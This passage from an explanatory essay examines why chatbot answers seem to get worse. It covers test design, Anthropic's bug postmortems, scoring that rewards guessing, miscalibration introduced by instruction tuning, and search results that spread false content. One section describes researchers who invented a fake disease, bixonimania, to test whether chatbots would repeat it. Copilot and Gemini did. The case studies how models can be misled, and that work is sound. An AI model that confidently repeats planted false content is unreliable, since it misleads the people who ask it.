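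Chen and colleagues then added such numbers to their test, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of guessing. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's behaviour had therefore changed, but the original figures exaggerated the loss of ability. Neither side examined the model's training data.

A test for collapse could miss false positives if it includes only positive cases. If a hospital tests a model only on X-rays with nodules, a model that reports a nodule in every patient gets a perfect score. Adding X-rays of healthy lungs would reveal the false positives.

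Scores can also fall when the model hasn't changed. When Artificial Analysis revised its test, it removed questions that models had come to answer easily, and most models' scores dropped. Suppose a model answers 4,000 of 6,000 questions correctly, and the revision removes 1,000 of the ones it got right. Its accuracy falls from 67% to 60%. Artificial Analysis says the drop comes from the new question set and does not reflect "model regression", but someone who compared only the published scores could easily conclude that the models had become worse.

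### Faults in running the model

Collapse happens in training, so it can't explain a decline in a model whose weights stayed the same. Faults in the software that runs the model can cause such a decline, sometimes with symptoms similar to those of collapse.

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs:

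- From 5 August, the system sent some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company balanced its traffic.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Some people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
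- A change to the way the software picks each token exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that prepares code for the chips. The most likely token sometimes disappeared from consideration.

Anthropic fixed the faults by correcting the routing and reversing the other changes, without retraining any model. This helps identify the cause, because restoring the old software would not bring back lost knowledge. A reader who saw only the garbled replies might have mistaken them for the incoherent text that small models produce in late collapse.

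Even a small routing bug can affect many people. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If 1% of messages are misrouted independently, someone who sends 36 has a 30% chance of being affected. But the faults clustered, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

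Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline. The company says this was because the tests were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Another decline followed in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that customers were cancelling subscriptions to Claude Code and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again described three causes, this time in the product built around the model:

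| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to save time | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April |

The bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive, and repetition is a well-known sign of collapse in small models. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing before one of a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. According to Anthropic, none of these changes affected people using the same models through its API. An outsider who suspects this kind of fault can therefore ask the product and the API the same questions. If only the product's answers have got worse, the cause is probably not the model's weights.

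Both explanations come from Anthropic, the company responsible, and a user quoted in Fortune doubted that it had found every problem. The complaints were mostly about poor or broken work, and nobody measured whether confident factual errors had become more common.

### Training that rewards guessing

A model can also give more false answers because its developer has taught it to guess. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual tests encourage guessing, since most of them score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. Jackson and colleagues cite that argument as a reason for penalising wrong answers.

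Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining earns nothing. A model with a probability q of being right expects

$$q - k(1-q)$$

points from answering, so answering pays whenever q is above k/(1+k). If k is zero, as on most tests, even an answer with a 1% chance of being right is worth giving. If k is 1, as in AA-Omniscience, answering pays only above 50%. Discouraging every answer below 90% would take a penalty of 9 points.

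The results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus fit this explanation. They answered about the same share of questions correctly (39% and 36%), but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, while Claude did so for only 48%. Developers' web data overlap a good deal, so the gap is unlikely to come from a difference in how much generated text the companies collected. A difference in how they trained the models to handle uncertainty is a more plausible cause, though the figures alone don't prove it.

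Training only on human data doesn't remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues also argue on statistical grounds that a model trained on error-free text will still make mistakes about facts that appear only once in it. False answers about rare facts are therefore expected with or without collapse. An auditor needs to know whether these errors have increased and whether the model now declines less often. If the model gets as many questions right as before but declines fewer, it has started to guess more, and the auditor need not assume that it lost any facts.

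### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Instruction tuning, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, can greatly increase overconfidence in a single step. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the raw and tuned versions of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU questions and read confidence from the probabilities of all four answer letters. These are the averages over the six models:

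| Version | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Tuning made the models somewhat more accurate but much worse calibrated. The chat format, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant, separately added a smaller calibration error. The effect varied widely between models. The smaller Gemma model's calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.42, while the largest Llama model's rose only from 0.06 to 0.11.

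The researchers then tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when it appears to be the model's own. They showed each model a question with one of the four options already filled in, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The models were more confident in the same answers when they were presented as their own, an effect the researchers call *ownership bias*. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "True", 18 when they used a percentage from the model's output, and 27 when they used a phrase from the output, ranging from "very low" to "very high".

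An auditor can cause this effect by accident. If they ask for confidence directly after the model's answer in one round of a test, then paste the answer into a new user message in the next, stated confidence will probably fall even if the model is the same.

Comparing the raw versions of open models can help separate the causes. If the new raw model is as accurate and well calibrated as the old one, and only the finished chatbot has become overconfident, the problem arose in tuning. Generated text could still be the cause, because developers also use synthetic examples for tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as main sources of poor calibration. Leading developers rarely release their raw models, so outsiders can't make this comparison for most popular chatbots.

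### False pages found by search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. If the pages they find get worse, their answers can get worse even if the model has not changed.

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers without peer review). The preprints thanked the Starship Enterprise. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" by April 2024, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some of the answers were to questions that described symptoms without naming the condition. *Nature* investigated the case in April 2026.

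These are confident errors about a rare subject, as the safety argument predicts. But people wrote the false pages, and no model had to train on another model's output. Four documents were enough because nothing else had been written about bixonimania to contradict them. For an ordinary disease, there would be thousands of accurate pages for each false one.

The published accounts don't show whether the chatbots found the pages by search or learned about them in training. The short time between the posts and the answers suggests search, at least in some cases, since developers usually need months to collect data and train a new model. Asking the same questions with search switched off would have helped distinguish the two.

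Human readers made the same mistake. According to an article on a nursing website, *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their paper.

Search can also create a feedback loop without any retraining. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* simulated search tools that retrieved pages written by AI, some of them derived from earlier AI answers. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports that the tools became increasingly likely to recommend the same things. Graphite sells advice on appearing in AI search results, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its finding agrees with the experiment by Wang and colleagues in which three models shared a growing collection of posts. This uniformity is easier to reverse than model collapse because removing the generated pages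 from the search index would restore the old range of sources.

In a 2025 column in The Register, Steven Vaughan-Nichols argued that AI search was getting worse and took this as a sign of model collapse. Futurism's article about the column also describes a Bloomberg study in which 11 models gave far more "unsafe" responses with retrieval than without it. The study compared the same models in both conditions, so model collapse, which is damage from training, can't explain the difference. The study also counted illegal and offensive content as "unsafe", along with misinformation, so it doesn't show how much less accurate the answers were with retrieval.

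Vaughan-Nichols may have been right that search results had worsened, but his column had none of the evidence needed to connect this with collapse. He would have needed answers to the same questions from two dates, with search switched on and off. If the answers got worse only with search on, the likely causes would be the pages or the way the tool chose them. If they got worse with search off too, the model itself could be the cause, but he would still have needed evidence about its training data.

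### An experiment that could attribute a decline

The most direct test would be to train models with the same size, amount of training and later tuning that differ only in how much generated text they learn from. Researchers would then test the models, without search, on facts grouped by rarity, and record wrong answers, confidence and refusals.

Comparing a model trained on web pages from before ChatGPT's release with one trained on recent pages doesn't isolate the effect of generated text, because the pages also differ in other ways. Recent pages cover new subjects, and some publishers now block the programs that collect training data. Testing only facts that were known in 2022 and haven't changed since would help, though recent pages may mention those facts less often.

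Another version uses only recent pages and replaces those that a detector flags as AI-written with human pages of the same kind and date. How well this works depends on the detector. Suppose 35% of the pages are generated and the detector wrongly flags 1.5% of human pages. If it catches 98% of the generated pages, about 1% of the remaining text is generated. If it catches only 70%, for example because people have rewritten many of the AI drafts, 14% is generated, and the two models differ much less than the researchers intended.

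The filter would also delete some useful human pages. To measure that damage, researchers can apply the same filter to old pages, where almost everything it deletes is human. This gives four models. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of rare-fact questions that get a confident wrong answer:

| Training text | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Pages from before ChatGPT | 8% | 9% |
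| Recent pages | 14% | 11% |

Confident errors are 6 points more common with recent pages than with old ones, but generated text doesn't account for all of that. On old pages, filtering raises errors by 1 point because it deletes useful human text. On recent pages it lowers them by 3. If the filter does the same damage to both, removing the generated text must have lowered errors by 4 points:

$$(14-11)-(8-9) = 4$$

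The remaining 2 points come from other differences between old and recent pages. Researchers would have to train each model several times with different random starting points, because a difference of a few points could otherwise be due to chance.

A 4-point effect would show that generated text does harm, but collapse also requires the damage to build up. To test for that, the researchers would have each model generate part of the next model's training text and check whether the gap widened over several generations. They could also vary the share of generated text, since a real effect should normally grow with that share.

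The small experiments by Bhandari and Lingthep and by Sumit and colleagues cover parts of this design. Neither used text collected from the web, so their models trained on data with a much higher share of generated text than a developer would find there.

Even a clear result from matched models wouldn't explain a decline in a particular chatbot. Its developer could investigate by training two smaller models on the new release's data, one with the newly added generated text and one with human text in its place. If the first made confident errors on rare facts more often than the second, that would be good evidence that the generated text had contributed to the decline. The developer could then repeat the comparison with larger models, because the effect may be weaker or stronger in the full-size model that people use.
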